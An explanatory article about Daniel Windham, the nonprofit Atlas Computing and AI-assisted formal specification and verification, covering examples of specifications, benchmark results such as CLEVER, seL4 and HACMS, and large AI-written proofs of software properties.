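# Daniel Windham and Atlas Computing on AI-assisted formal specification and verification

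## Who is Daniel Windham, and what did he work on at Atlas Computing?

Daniel Windham is a software developer who joined Atlas Computing, a small American nonprofit, as its first software lead and later became its chief technology officer. Atlas proposed that AI should help people write down exactly what a piece of software must do, then produce the software and a mathematical proof, which a computer can check, that it does so. Before Atlas, Windham worked on programming tools and co-led software development on a US military research project whose software wrote other software. Most of what Atlas published comes from its chief executive, Evan Miyazono, or from the organization as a whole, so Windham's own opinions on the subject are largely unknown.

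### Code, specification and proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its formal specification for every input the specification covers. A formal specification states what the system must or must not do, in a language with exact mathematical meaning. Atlas Computing's two-page paper *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification* describes verified software as having three parts: the code, the specification, and a proof that the code meets the specification.

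A small function from the internals of the programming language Python shows how the parts fit together. Given a start, a stop and a step, it counts the numbers in a sequence. From 0 up to but not including 10, in steps of 3, there are four of them (0, 3, 6 and 9). When the step is positive and the start lies below the stop, the code computes

1 + (stop − 1 − start) / step

and throws away any remainder from the division. In the example that gives 1 + 9/3 = 4.

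A specification for this function would require the answer to equal the number of whole numbers k, counting from zero, for which start + k × step is less than stop, without mentioning the formula. The proof has to show that the formula gives this count. Since these are whole numbers, start + k × step is less than stop exactly when it is at most stop − 1. So the largest possible k is (stop − 1 − start) / step, rounded down, and because k starts at zero, the count is one more than that.

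A tester would check the function's answers on some inputs, but the argument above covers all inputs, so whoever writes it has to deal with the awkward ones. The function's real code is in C, where a whole number has a fixed amount of space, and the distance between a very low start and a very high stop can overflow the usual format. The code therefore switches to a format in which arithmetic wraps round to zero at 2^64, and a full proof must show that the wrapping never makes the count wrong. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate this function and thousands of others into Lean, line by line, with the wrapping arithmetic written out. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. Their proofs apply only to the Lean translations, and the evidence that each translation matches the original C comes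 from testing on tens of thousands of inputs.

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI systems write proofs and the computer checks them. The checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and from what came before. It should reject a wrong proof whether an expert or an unreliable language model wrote it, which is the main reason for pairing formal verification with AI. But the checker cannot determine whether the specification is right. If someone wrote "at most stop" where Python's users expect "less than stop", the checker would test proofs about the code against the wrong count. Specification validation means checking that a specification describes what people want, and no proof about the code can establish that.

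Formal verification is decades old but remained rare because it was expensive. Atlas cited an estimate that verified code in one project cost roughly twice as much as comparable unverified code. VentureBeat reports that verification often takes eight lines of proof for each line of code, and quotes an estimate by Jason Gross, who later worked at Atlas, that his doctoral project on verified cryptography took fifteen person-years. These figures measure different things, and costs vary considerably with what is being proved. In October 2026, a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic and Gross's company, Theorem, showed how much AI had lowered the cost. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the language model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. When Atlas started three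 years earlier, cheap verification by AI was still a forecast.

### Windham's work before Atlas

The fullest account of Windham's career is *Daniel Windham*, a short profile from Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy that later funded Atlas. According to the profile, Windham worked on programming environments and human-computer interaction at the MIT Media Lab, Y Combinator Research and Coda, a company that makes a document editor. The profile gives no dates for these jobs.

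Windham is the second of five authors on one Media Lab research paper, *Kinetic Blocks* (Schoessler et al., 2015). The team used a shape display, a surface made of pins that a computer raises and lowers. They showed that the pins could stack loose blocks into structures, take the structures apart, and catapult blocks into place. They also built special blocks that turned the pins' vertical movement into rotation or sideways motion.

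A personal page from the following year, *Daniel Windham* (as of May 2016), is almost certainly his, because it lists the same shape-display research. On it, Windham (2016) described an interest in how people "model, manipulate, and think about complex systems" and called current software "fragile, messy, bloated, and incomprehensible". He wanted to open programming to more people, and his projects included a tool that displays a Python program as it runs. The page predates Atlas by seven years and doesn't mention proofs or specifications, but it shows that he was already worried about whether people can understand the software they depend on.

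His next recorded job was on STITCHES (System-of-systems Technology Integration Tool Chain for Heterogeneous Electronic Systems), a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Schmidt Sciences says he "co-led software development and usability" there. Armed forces own equipment of many ages and makes that cannot exchange data. DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020) describes how STITCHES generated middleware, software that converts one system's messages into a form another can use. The systems, some of which the military had deployed more than 40 years before, could then exchange data without being upgraded to a common standard.

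In a conference talk, *Global interoperability without global consensus, a DARPA solution via the STITCHES toolchain*, the programme manager, Jones, describes software that searches a graph for a route between two systems' messages and then optimises the resulting conversion. Roughly, if the graph holds a conversion from format A to format B and another from B to C, the toolchain can assemble one from A to C without anyone writing it by hand. The figures for its speed come from officials speaking for their own programme. Jones said the process takes minutes to hours, compared with months or years for the usual approach. Tim Grayson, who ran the responsible DARPA office, told Breaking Defense that it took about 45 minutes in early trials with combinations of systems that military operators had chosen.

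STITCHES was used, though, in an Air Force exercise in August and September 2020, where it carried the machine-to-machine messages used to launch fighters and intercept cruise missiles. Defense Daily later reported that it had moved from DARPA to the Air Force as a fielded system. In *350th Spectrum Warfare Wing and Partners Demonstrate New EMS Capabilities*, Carkhuff, an Air Force officer, described a further flight test in Arizona. This lends some support to Schmidt Sciences' description of STITCHES as one of DARPA's most successful programmes of the past decade. It is impossible to judge how much of the success belongs to Windham, since DARPA's account names the managers but none of the developers.

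STITCHES resembles what Atlas later proposed in that people describe what they need and a program generates the code. DARPA claimed speed and compatibility for STITCHES, but not proof that the generated code was correct.

### Atlas Computing, from two people to a change of plan

Miyazono came to Atlas from Protocol Labs, a technology company where he had led research after a doctorate in applied physics, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Evan Miyazono*. He "founded" Atlas, according to Convergent Research's *Evan Miyazono*, but Foresight Institute's *Evan Miyazono* calls him a co-founder without naming the other founder. No source calls Windham a co-founder, though he would be the obvious guess.

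*Announcing Atlas Computing* (Miyazono, 2024) introduced the organisation on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, on 12 April 2024. Atlas had formed in October 2023 and had raised nearly $1 million, mostly from Protocol Labs and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. At the time of the announcement, it had no office, and its only staff were Miyazono, the chief executive, and Windham, the "software lead". They planned to build prototypes that would complement Safeguarded AI, a research programme at the British government agency ARIA, from which Atlas had received no money.

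The plan was to use AI to make formal methods, the family of techniques that includes formal verification, far easier to use. It also included a competition to forecast the toxicity of molecules, intended to show that people could write objective specifications for physical systems too. In the first of a series of emails to supporters, *Atlas Computing updates*, Miyazono (2024) set the toxicity project aside for a month or two and described the work so far as mostly fundraising, planning, writing and meeting people. He had found supporters of AI-assisted verification at DARPA, the National Security Agency and Amazon's cloud business, among others, and thought the main obstacle was a shortage of trained people.

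Atlas developed its technical work with the Topos Institute, a mathematical research organisation. Miyazono's *Atlas Computing updates* of April 2024 says the two organisations were completing a contract for a roadmap towards cheaper formal methods. By July, Atlas had quietly released a report on AI-powered tools for verification, written after work with Shaowei Lin of Topos. The most specific public description of what Windham was building at Atlas is in Miyazono's *Atlas Computing updates* of July 2024, which reports a new contract "so Daniel and Shaowei can build some prototypes from the roadmap" during the rest of the year.

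Schmidt Sciences then gave Atlas a grant for an AI tool to generate, review and validate formal specifications, which became a prototype editor called the Specification IDE. Schmidt Sciences describes the project as a partnership between Miyazono and Windham, who was by then chief technology officer. Open Collective's *Atlas Computing* page lists $300,000 from Schmidt Sciences since February 2025, out of about $2.07 million raised from all donors by 2026. It also lists $250,000 from Protocol Labs and $805,000 from a donor-advised fund at Silicon Valley Bank. The $805,000 probably came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, because Miyazono had reported shortly before that $800,000 in grants was on the way from that fund.

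Atlas used the grant to hire a specialist, Gross, for the grant's ten months, according to Miyazono's *Atlas Computing updates* of March 2025, and chose ordinary-language descriptions of cryptography as the first material to formalise. By the April 2025 *Atlas Computing updates*, Atlas had already "spun out" Gross to work on more ambitious autoformalization, the use of AI to translate ordinary language into formal statements. Gross founded Theorem with the machine-learning engineer Rajashree Agrawal that year, as Y Combinator's *Jobs at Theorem* records, and the company later raised $6 million. Lin returned to Atlas part-time to work on the Specification IDE, and Alexandre Rademaker joined him, also part-time. Atlas also agreed to supply specifications to the Beneficial AI Foundation, which would prove that code met them.

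In August 2025 Atlas Computing changed direction. It told supporters that it would concentrate on listing important, neglected problems related to powerful AI, with possible solutions and the skills each would need, so that specialists could take them up through startups, laboratories, think tanks or governments. In the same message Miyazono announced a fellowship at Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up research organisations of limited scope and duration. He thought formal verification and the governance of AI hardware both made more sense at that scale, and much of his work on them would continue there. Atlas also continued some work on formal verification. In the November *Atlas Computing updates*, Miyazono reported that it had held a conference on formal methods and AI and published its list of openings for new organisations. It planned another such conference for June 2026.

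### What Windham signed, and where others only name him

Windham wrote the 2015 paper and the 2016 page, at least in part, but neither concerns Atlas. There seems to be no public talk, essay or forum comment in which he explains Atlas's work. Miyazono signed the founding announcement and the emails to supporters, and gave all the recorded talks on Atlas's agenda that the Foresight Institute lists. The two-page paper on formal verification names no author. As one of two employees, Windham probably helped shape these texts, but nobody has said which ideas were his.

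Miyazono's emails mostly mention Windham in lists of names. Miyazono asks supporters with a hobby project to offer, or a suggestion for Atlas, to write to both him and Windham. The travel tables list Windham for a workshop on mathematical assurance for national security at Idaho National Laboratory in April 2024, and for a meeting at NIST, the US standards agency, that July. The last dated entry is for 19 February 2025, when he was to join a London meeting of the Safety-Critical Rust Consortium by video. (Rust is a programming language whose design rules out many memory errors.) These entries record plans. Miyazono sent the email with the February entry a month after the meeting but admitted that he had not updated its tenses, so it does not confirm that Windham attended. There is also no record of what Windham said at the three events.

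Miyazono's emails of April, August and November 2025 report arrivals, departures and new roles but don't mention Windham. Open Collective's list of the Atlas team omits him too, but it also omits Miyazono, so this is weak evidence that he left. Schmidt Sciences' undated profile calls him chief technology officer in the present tense. No source states whether or when Windham left Atlas, or what he has worked on since February 2025.

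## How would AI help people write specifications and verified code, and is the specification the harder part?

Windham is a listed co-author of one Atlas document, the July 2024 report on AI-powered verification tools that Miyazono calls the toolchain report. In a list of research in *Program Synthesis*, Lin credits the report to Shaowei Lin, Evan Miyazono and Daniel Windham, and gives its title as "AI-Assisted Code Code Specification, Synthesis and Verification" (the second "Code" is presumably a slip). Lin doesn't specify who did what, so the list connects Windham to the overall plan but not to any particular argument.

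Dougherty (2024) wanted a roadmap "all the way down to estimates of headcount" and thanked Atlas for providing one in the report. Dougherty wrote this in *july 2024 welcome edition*, the first issue of a newsletter on AI systems whose outputs come with checkable safety evidence. Lin presented the work in talks that year. One, *Safety by Shared Synthesis* (Lin, 2024), partly covered what Lin had learned about "shared synthesis", which means building specifications, programs and proofs collaboratively.

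### From a request to a proved program

The two-page paper from Atlas Computing lists four kinds of tool. The first would use an AI model to draft a formal specification from a request in ordinary language, or from the old code if there is any. For example, someone could ask for the Python function described earlier, which counts the numbers from a start up to a stop in equal steps, and the model would return a formal specification for it.

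Someone who can read the formal language then has to check the draft, and the errors can be very small. "If the step is positive, the answer is the count" is a reasonable requirement. "The step is positive and the answer is the count" looks almost the same, but no program can satisfy it, because the caller chooses the step and may choose a negative one. A draft based on old code may also include a bug as a requirement, and the new program would then have to reproduce it.

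The second kind of tool would help people understand and compare specifications, and find edge cases. The request above doesn't cover the case where the start is already past the stop. One draft specification might require the answer 0 and another might allow any answer, so a comparison tool could show the user this difference for a start of 10 and a stop of 0 and let them choose. Microsoft Research's *trusted ai assisted programming* lists a related system, TiCoder, which uses tests to help the user clarify what the code should do.

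In *Announcing Atlas Computing*, Miyazono wanted users to be able to question a specification with "non-learned tools", meaning software that doesn't use machine learning. That seems sensible, since a model that misread a request while drafting could easily misread it again while checking. But a person still makes the final judgement, and may approve a specification without noticing that a case is missing.

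A separate system would then generate a program from the approved specification, with little or no human input. In another talk, *AI-assisted coding*, Lin argued for code that is correct by construction over code that a language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Usually, correct by construction means that the system turns the specification into a program in small steps that each preserve correctness, building the proof along with the program. *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software*, an academic roadmap with much the same sequence of steps, adds that a synthesis tool can target code that suits formal methods from the start.

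Atlas also expected maintenance to become easier, because the system could generate a new program from the old specification when a library changed. The main risk at this step is that the program meets the specification but fails to do something everyone took for granted, such as finish in a reasonable time.

The last tool would supply objective evidence that the program meets the specification, ideally a proof that a proof assistant can check. If it fails, users can at least see that they have no accepted proof, but they may not know why. The program may have a bug, the specification may be impossible to meet, or the theorem may be true but too hard for the prover.

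### InterAgent and the Specification IDE

Atlas's own prototypes dealt with the first half of this sequence. In October 2024, Miyazono's *Q4 kickoff update* announced that Atlas, by then four people, would start with InterAgent, a prototype to test whether software developers could easily write and debug formal specifications with AI's help. InterAgent was to use Aeneas, a framework that translates Rust code into the language of a proof assistant such as Lean or Coq (now called Rocq). Developers could then add statements about what the translated code should do.

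Atlas doesn't seem to have published an answer. Miyazono's next email to supporters, sent in March 2025, doesn't mention InterAgent.

The technical route was a good choice, though. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how engineers used Rust, Aeneas and Lean to prove that cryptographic code implements two published standards, SHA-3 and ML-KEM, with AI agents writing proofs. Because specialists did this work, it doesn't answer InterAgent's question about ordinary developers. Slides from Lean (2026) describe Anneal, a tool closer to InterAgent's aim, which lets developers write Lean specifications in the comments of Rust code and is meant for AI agents to use.

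By March 2025 Atlas had moved on to its editor, the Specification IDE. It planned to start with cryptography, and Miyazono hoped the editor might later handle other kinds of policy. Cryptography is a fairly easy place to start because published standards describe the algorithms precisely, which leaves a translator less to guess. In April Miyazono wrote that Atlas was sending Schmidt Sciences monthly updates on the project. However, his emails to supporters contain no test results, and there seems to be no published evaluation of the editor, so it is unknown whether it helped anyone write a better specification.

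### A proof that protects nothing

Cryptography also shows how a specification can fail while every proof about it succeeds. Take an encryption program whose messages and keys are whole numbers from 0 to 255. An obvious requirement is that decrypting an encrypted message gives the message back, for every key k and message m:

decrypt(k, encrypt(k, m)) = m

A program that returns the message unchanged satisfies this, and the proof is trivial. With key 7 and message 42, the ciphertext (the encrypted message) is 42, and decrypting it gives 42 again.

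Someone might notice this and add a rule that the ciphertext must differ from the message. A program that adds 1, wrapping from 255 to 0, satisfies both rules. It turns 42 into 43, and decryption subtracts the 1. Lean would accept a proof of this too. But the program never uses the key, so anyone who knows the method can read every message.

The second rule does harm because it forbids a perfectly secret cipher. Suppose the program adds the key instead of 1, again wrapping round, so that key 7 turns 42 into 49. If the key is random and the sender uses it only once, every ciphertext is equally likely whatever the message was, and an eavesdropper learns nothing. But key 0 leaves the message unchanged, which breaks the second rule. The German Enigma machine never encrypted a letter as itself, and Allied codebreakers used that fact to rule out wrong guesses about a message.

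A better specification would describe what an eavesdropper can learn. In its simplest form, it says that for any two messages m₁ and m₂ and any ciphertext c, a random key is equally likely to turn either message into c:

Pr[encrypt(k, m₁) = c] = Pr[encrypt(k, m₂) = c]

The program that adds 1 fails because it turns 42 into 43 with probability 1 and 41 into 43 with probability 0. Practical ciphers reuse their keys, so they need a weaker and more complicated definition based on what an attacker with limited computing power can work out.

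*Properties for the People* (Pierce, 2026) defines a specification as a description of allowed behaviours. Under that definition, it is easy to check that a specification still allows the behaviour you want, but much harder to check that it excludes everything you don't want, because you have to think of each unwanted behaviour first.

### Why cheap proofs would make specification the bottleneck

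As people automate more of the programming, the specification has to contain more. A human programmer asked for encryption knows what it is for and won't return the message unchanged, but a program-synthesis system that works only from the formal rule might.

A developer can let an AI system attempt a proof a thousand times and keep the attempt that the proof assistant accepts, but there is no such checker for specifications. So as proofs become easier to produce, specification should take up a growing share of the work and of the remaining risk.

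The first half of that argument has held up well. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. Within a year, Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The Lean slides also describe a project by the computer scientist Ilya Sergey, who verified part of the Move programming language with Claude's help. The work took 39,000 lines of Lean and 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled repairs and routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight.

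Several researchers have reached the same conclusion about what remains to be solved. In a keynote at the programming-languages conference PLDI, Kim (2026) called validation the new bottleneck. A LessWrong post, *how to solve secure program synthesis*, accepts that programs and proofs are both becoming easy to generate but still treats the overall problem as unsolved.

Atlas had organised its work around this idea by April 2025, when it left the proofs to the Beneficial AI Foundation and kept the job of "ensuring your spec is correct", in Miyazono's words. Windham probably shared this view, since he co-wrote the toolchain report, but no source quotes him making the argument.

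### How well AI writes specifications

Specification could be the harder part for people but stop being a bottleneck if AI does it well enough. *Clever* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests this directly with a benchmark of 161 small programming problems. For each one, an AI system reads a description in ordinary language, writes a specification in Lean, and has to prove it equivalent to a human-written reference specification. It then has to write a program and prove that the program meets the reference specification. Most similar benchmarks, including one from 2025 that Lin co-wrote, supply the specification and test only the later steps, so there is less evidence about specification than about proof.

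In the original study, the best systems completed one problem out of 161. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tried again with newer AI agents in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 159 problems (98.8%) in at least one of three runs. The first two runs, which covered every problem, reached 91.3% and 97.5%.

The word "arguably" matters here because Claude judged each specification itself. After writing a specification, Claude tried to prove it equivalent to the reference. If it couldn't, the specification still counted as valid when Claude argued that the reference was wrong, or that both were defensible readings of the description. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's output and found its arguments reliable.

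Only 67 specifications (41.6%) passed CLEVER's stricter rule, which requires a proof of equivalence. Errors in the benchmark explain much of that gap. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, even though the benchmark was built carefully and each specification covers a single small function. CLEVER's creators reviewed the findings and accepted all of them. Fifteen of the 80 specifications used "and" where "if" belonged, as in the counting example above.

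Claude still proved programs correct against 34 of the faulty references. This was the encryption problem again, but this time by accident. Proof attempts alone exposed only about half of the errors, and comparing two specifications exposed most of the rest.

Specification was harder than proof under strict scoring, but not under lenient scoring. On the problems with sound references, Claude's second run produced a specification equivalent to the reference for only 70%, but a valid one for 95%. It wrote a program and proved it correct for about 90%. Requiring equivalence is too harsh because it penalises reasonable readings of the request. But accepting any valid specification is too generous for anyone who will use the program, since a reasonable reading may still not be what the person meant. The readings differed most often over inputs at the edge of what the function should accept.

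CLEVER's problems are also easy in that each comes with a short description of one function, which real software often lacks. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* that real codebases frequently have no specifications and that good ones take a lot of work to write.

Tests are a possible substitute. In a property-based test, a programmer states a rule and the computer tries it on many generated inputs, so the rule is already a partial specification. In *FVSpec*, Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues (2026) collected 11,039 such tests from real Python projects and automatically translated 2,772 of them into Lean. This produced 9,415 specifications, because they kept several translations of a test when none was clearly the best. They call the translation challenging, and their keeping several versions suggests that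 choosing the right one is a large part of the difficulty.

### Testing the specification itself

Property-based testing can also help with validation. For example, a specification for the counting function might require only that every number counted lies below the stop. For the sequence from 0 to 10 in steps of 3, that would permit the right answer, 4, but also 3 and 2. Testing random answers would soon show that the specification accepts several answers when only one is correct.

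In May 2026, Feng and Sergey recommended this kind of testing in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a post on the blog Proofs and Intuitions. They found that 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks were too weak. In a notice for the post, Sergey (2026) wrote that the method "surprisingly outperforms symbolic methods", which attempt a proof instead of running tests, at finding faults in Lean specifications written by language models. Sergey has since co-founded &Truth, a company that aims to specify all the world's software and prove it correct.

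Property-based testing takes little effort, but it misses a lot. On CLEVER, tests by Feng, Sergey and others flagged 18 problems as defective, while the agents in the later audit found faults in 80 references. Testing also wouldn't have exposed the cipher that adds 1 unless someone had first thought to test for secrecy. Kim suggests running tests and proofs side by side. A property that passes its tests on a real system is worth trying to prove, and a proved property still needs testing on that system, because it may differ from the model in the proof.

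### Specifications as long as the code

All of this assumes that a specification is easier to get right than the program. In a December 2025 forum discussion, *The Coming Need for Formal Specification*, someone who used to write formal specifications objected that this is true only for some problems. It is true of a file system, which does complicated work to place data on a disk but shows users little more than large arrays of bytes, so a short specification can describe correct behaviour. The commenter argued that specification gets harder as more of a system is visible from outside. An exact specification of tax software would have to state nearly every rule in the code, so it might be about as long as the program and just as likely to contain mistakes.

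Even if AI writes the long specification, somebody still has to read it, so this difficulty remains. Keles likes the idea of automatic proof but calls autoformalization "shaky ground" for a program that people are supposed to trust fully.

The usual reply is that a specification doesn't have to be complete to be useful. "This program never reads memory outside its bounds" is short, and it applies to thousands of programs with different purposes. The round-trip rule for encryption doesn't guarantee secrecy, but it would catch a cipher that corrupts messages. Pierce recommends using such properties to tell AI agents what to do. I think this reply succeeds, but accepting it means giving up the idea that a proof makes a program correct in general.

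Weissenbacher (2026) discusses a test of verified software written in Lean and quotes the testers' finding that, across 105 million executions, the application code had no memory errors of the kinds they looked for. But the testers found faults in unverified parts, including the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs. They also found a way to make the program stop responding, which they attributed to "a missing specification".

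## Can verification protect old software and critical infrastructure?

Atlas Computing's main argument for verification was security. Its two-page paper is undated, but its newest dated sources are news reports from the end of January 2024, so Atlas probably wrote it soon afterwards. In it, Atlas argues that the software in power plants, cars, pacemakers and routers is vulnerable, and that AI will reduce the skill needed to attack it. AI systems may eventually produce a patch for a flaw and an exploit (a working attack on it) at the same time. That would favour the attacker, who can use the exploit at once, while the patch takes time to reach every machine.

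A proof would end this race for any kind of flaw it covers, because the developer would remove the flaw before anyone installed the program. Atlas expected AI to make such proofs widely affordable "in years not decades". Lin used the same phrase in the abstract of the September 2024 talk, which outlined the toolchain report that Windham co-wrote. Co-writing that report is Windham's closest link to the security argument in the public record.

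The paper's figures on coding assistants are out of date because they concern models several generations old. Atlas cited an experiment in which GitHub's Copilot cut the time a software project took by 55%, and a 2022 study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code.

Attackers have gained abilities of the kind Atlas feared. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. That June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. Better exploitation is enough to threaten old equipment, because attackers can use flaws that were published years ago and never patched. Galois' *You Can’t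 Patch Your Way Out of This* makes much the same case as Atlas for proof over patching, though Galois sells verification work.

### What HACMS and seL4 proved

Atlas's most striking example is HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a DARPA programme of the 2010s that built vehicles to resist hacking. One of its best-known tests used an unmanned Boeing helicopter called Little Bird. A red team, specialists who play the attacker, started with full control of the Linux system that ran the camera, which was one part of the helicopter's mission computer. They couldn't break into the rest of the computer or disturb the flight.

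The barrier that held them was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which memory and devices each program may use. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel's C code does only what its formal specification allows. Further proofs show that, under this specification, one program can't read or change another's memory without permission. The original proof assumed that the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written processor instructions worked correctly. It also didn't cover timing channels, through which one program learns another's secrets from how long operations take.

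These proofs cover the isolation between programs, not whether the programs themselves are correct, and HACMS left parts of its vehicles unverified. Atlas quotes a red-team member who said they might be unable to imagine a way in "if you fully deployed HACMS technologies", but this is a guess about full deployment, not a test result.

HACMS is more useful for old software than Atlas's short mention suggests. The engineers didn't have to verify the camera's Linux system because they could use seL4 to isolate it in a compartment. An operator could isolate an old control program the same way if the machine can run seL4 underneath it. An attacker who compromised the old program would still gain access to whatever it controls.

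Atlas's aviation precedent is weaker. Certification of flight-critical software relies mostly on reviews and on tests against written requirements, though manufacturers may use formal proofs in place of some of them. Atlas, citing a 1995 report, instead calls formal methods the de facto standard for showing that such software is safe.

The estimate that verified code costs about twice as much as comparable unverified code also needs care. Atlas cites an online video for it and doesn't name the project. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. Some of that effort produced tools that later projects could reuse. A factor of two may be fair compared with software built to a very high standard without proofs, which is also expensive, but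 it would be far too low compared with ordinary commercial code.

### Old code that nobody specified

The seL4 team designed their kernel so that they could prove properties of it, but most old software wasn't designed for verification. The people who knew what a thirty-year-old controller should do may have retired, and its manual may be out of date. The code is then the best record of what the controller does, but engineers can't tell from the code alone whether that behavior is correct.

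Suppose an old program fills a water tank and should stop the pump when the level reaches 90%. The sensor reports whole percentages, and the programmer wrote "more than 90" by mistake, so the pump stops at 91. An AI system that infers the specification from the code will make 91 the rule, and a proof that the code follows the rule will succeed.

A reviewer with the manual might notice the mistake and correct the rule to 90. But suppose someone had already added a second program that opens the outlet valve when the reading is 91. After the correction, the pump stops at 90 and the valve never opens. If no document mentions this dependence, even a careful review of the first program won't reveal it.

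AI can help with the inference, and the attempt often turns up bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate one of the company's software kits into Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, discuss this example in *The proof is in the spec*. They accept that the bugs are real but deny that such a run shows the code is correct, because a proof covers only the model and specification that the AI wrote down.

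Rewriting old code avoids some of its defects, but someone still has to know what the code should do. Whoever rewrote the pump program, for example, would still have to choose between 90 and 91. *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language* (Hansen, 2026) recommends verifying existing code where possible and rewriting the rest. The host's notes to *The Great Security Update*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, look forward to a "society-wide software re-write" by AI.

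A developer can avoid that choice by proving only a general property, such as the absence of memory errors. The largest study so far took this approach.

### One property for 123 libraries

Anthropic published its study with Theorem on 22 October 2026. Gross, whom Atlas hired in 2025, is one of the study's fifteen authors, but there is no evidence that Atlas or Windham took part.

All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests on open-source software. A fuzz test feeds a program generated inputs and checks for crashes. Somebody first has to write a small program, called a fuzz target, that passes arbitrary bytes to some of the library's functions. Anyone who writes one is already assuming that no input should make it crash.

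Anthropic and Theorem turned that assumption into a theorem. For each compiled program P, it says roughly:

for every input x smaller than 64 MB, P exits normally when it runs on x.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal exit rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions (assertions are checks that programmers put in the code). Claude wrote proofs for 239 fuzz targets, and the proof assistant Rocq checked them.

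No amount of fuzzing could establish this. There are 256^10, or about 1.2 × 10^24, possible inputs of just ten bytes, and a computer trying a billion per second would need about 38 million years to test them all.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the total length of the proofs as about 180 million lines. The proof for a program of 18,000 processor instructions has some 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. These proofs are far too long for people to read, but people only need to review the statement of the theorem and the model of the computer.

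Anthropic said the work took a few weeks, but neither EconoTimes nor OpenNET reports what it cost or how many hours people spent on it. Several verification specialists co-wrote the study, so it is weak evidence about what an ordinary maintainer could do alone.

A proof attempt can also expose a bug, because the prover gets stuck where the theorem is false. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One, in the XML-reading library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Some of the theorems therefore concern repaired code, which protects users only once they install it. Claude failed on some targets, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for these so that others can try.

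The theorem holds within a model of the computer in which each program runs as a single thread, contains all its libraries, has a fixed amount of memory, and runs on Linux and on hardware that behaves as expected. Real programs often run several threads at once, and the proof doesn't cover bugs that depend on the threads' timing. The theorem also covers only the functions that a fuzz target calls, in the way it calls them.

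Claude's proofs concern programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that is easier to model than most. Because the proofs are about compiled code, nobody has to trust the compiler, but they don't cover the different instructions that a server with an x86 processor runs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof about the complete run of a Linux program compiled for x86. The two companies behind it believe it is the first such proof to be published. Proofs about compiled code could be especially useful for old equipment whose source code the manufacturer has lost.

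Anthropic also tried the other two approaches. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard, so nobody had to infer a specification from the code. It also wrote a new interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one, and the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. According to OpenNET, the roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases. Even a small difference could matter to a system that depends on the old behaviour.

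### What a general property leaves out

The study suggests that proofs against crashes and memory errors don't need a specification written from scratch for each program. But people had already done some of the specification work when they wrote the fuzz targets, because they had to decide for each library which functions to call and which assertions to include. The private software in an electrical substation may have no fuzz targets, so someone would have to write them before Claude could start.

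Many security flaws also never cause a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs, which break the implicit rules for how software should work but rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A login page that accepts an empty password can exit normally on every input, and so can the pump program that stops at 91. Anthropic tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs and found that the simplest worked best, but such a search can't prove that none remain. Proving that the login page rejects empty passwords requires someone to specify who is allowed to log in.

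Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code verifies software against a more specific specification. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) applied the system to libsignal, the main implementation of the protocol that protects messages in the Signal app. A person guides one AI agent as it writes the specifications in Lean. Other agents then search for proofs on their own, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean checks it against the approved specification. Atlas proposed a similar division of labour.

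The agents proved that the compiled code has forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. They also proved post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become private again after a theft, once the two sides have exchanged new keys. The proofs also cover authentication and the secrecy of the handshake, in which the two devices first agree on keys. A program could satisfy Anthropic's no-crash theorem without having any of these properties. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) stress in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that the guarantees extend to individual machine instructions.

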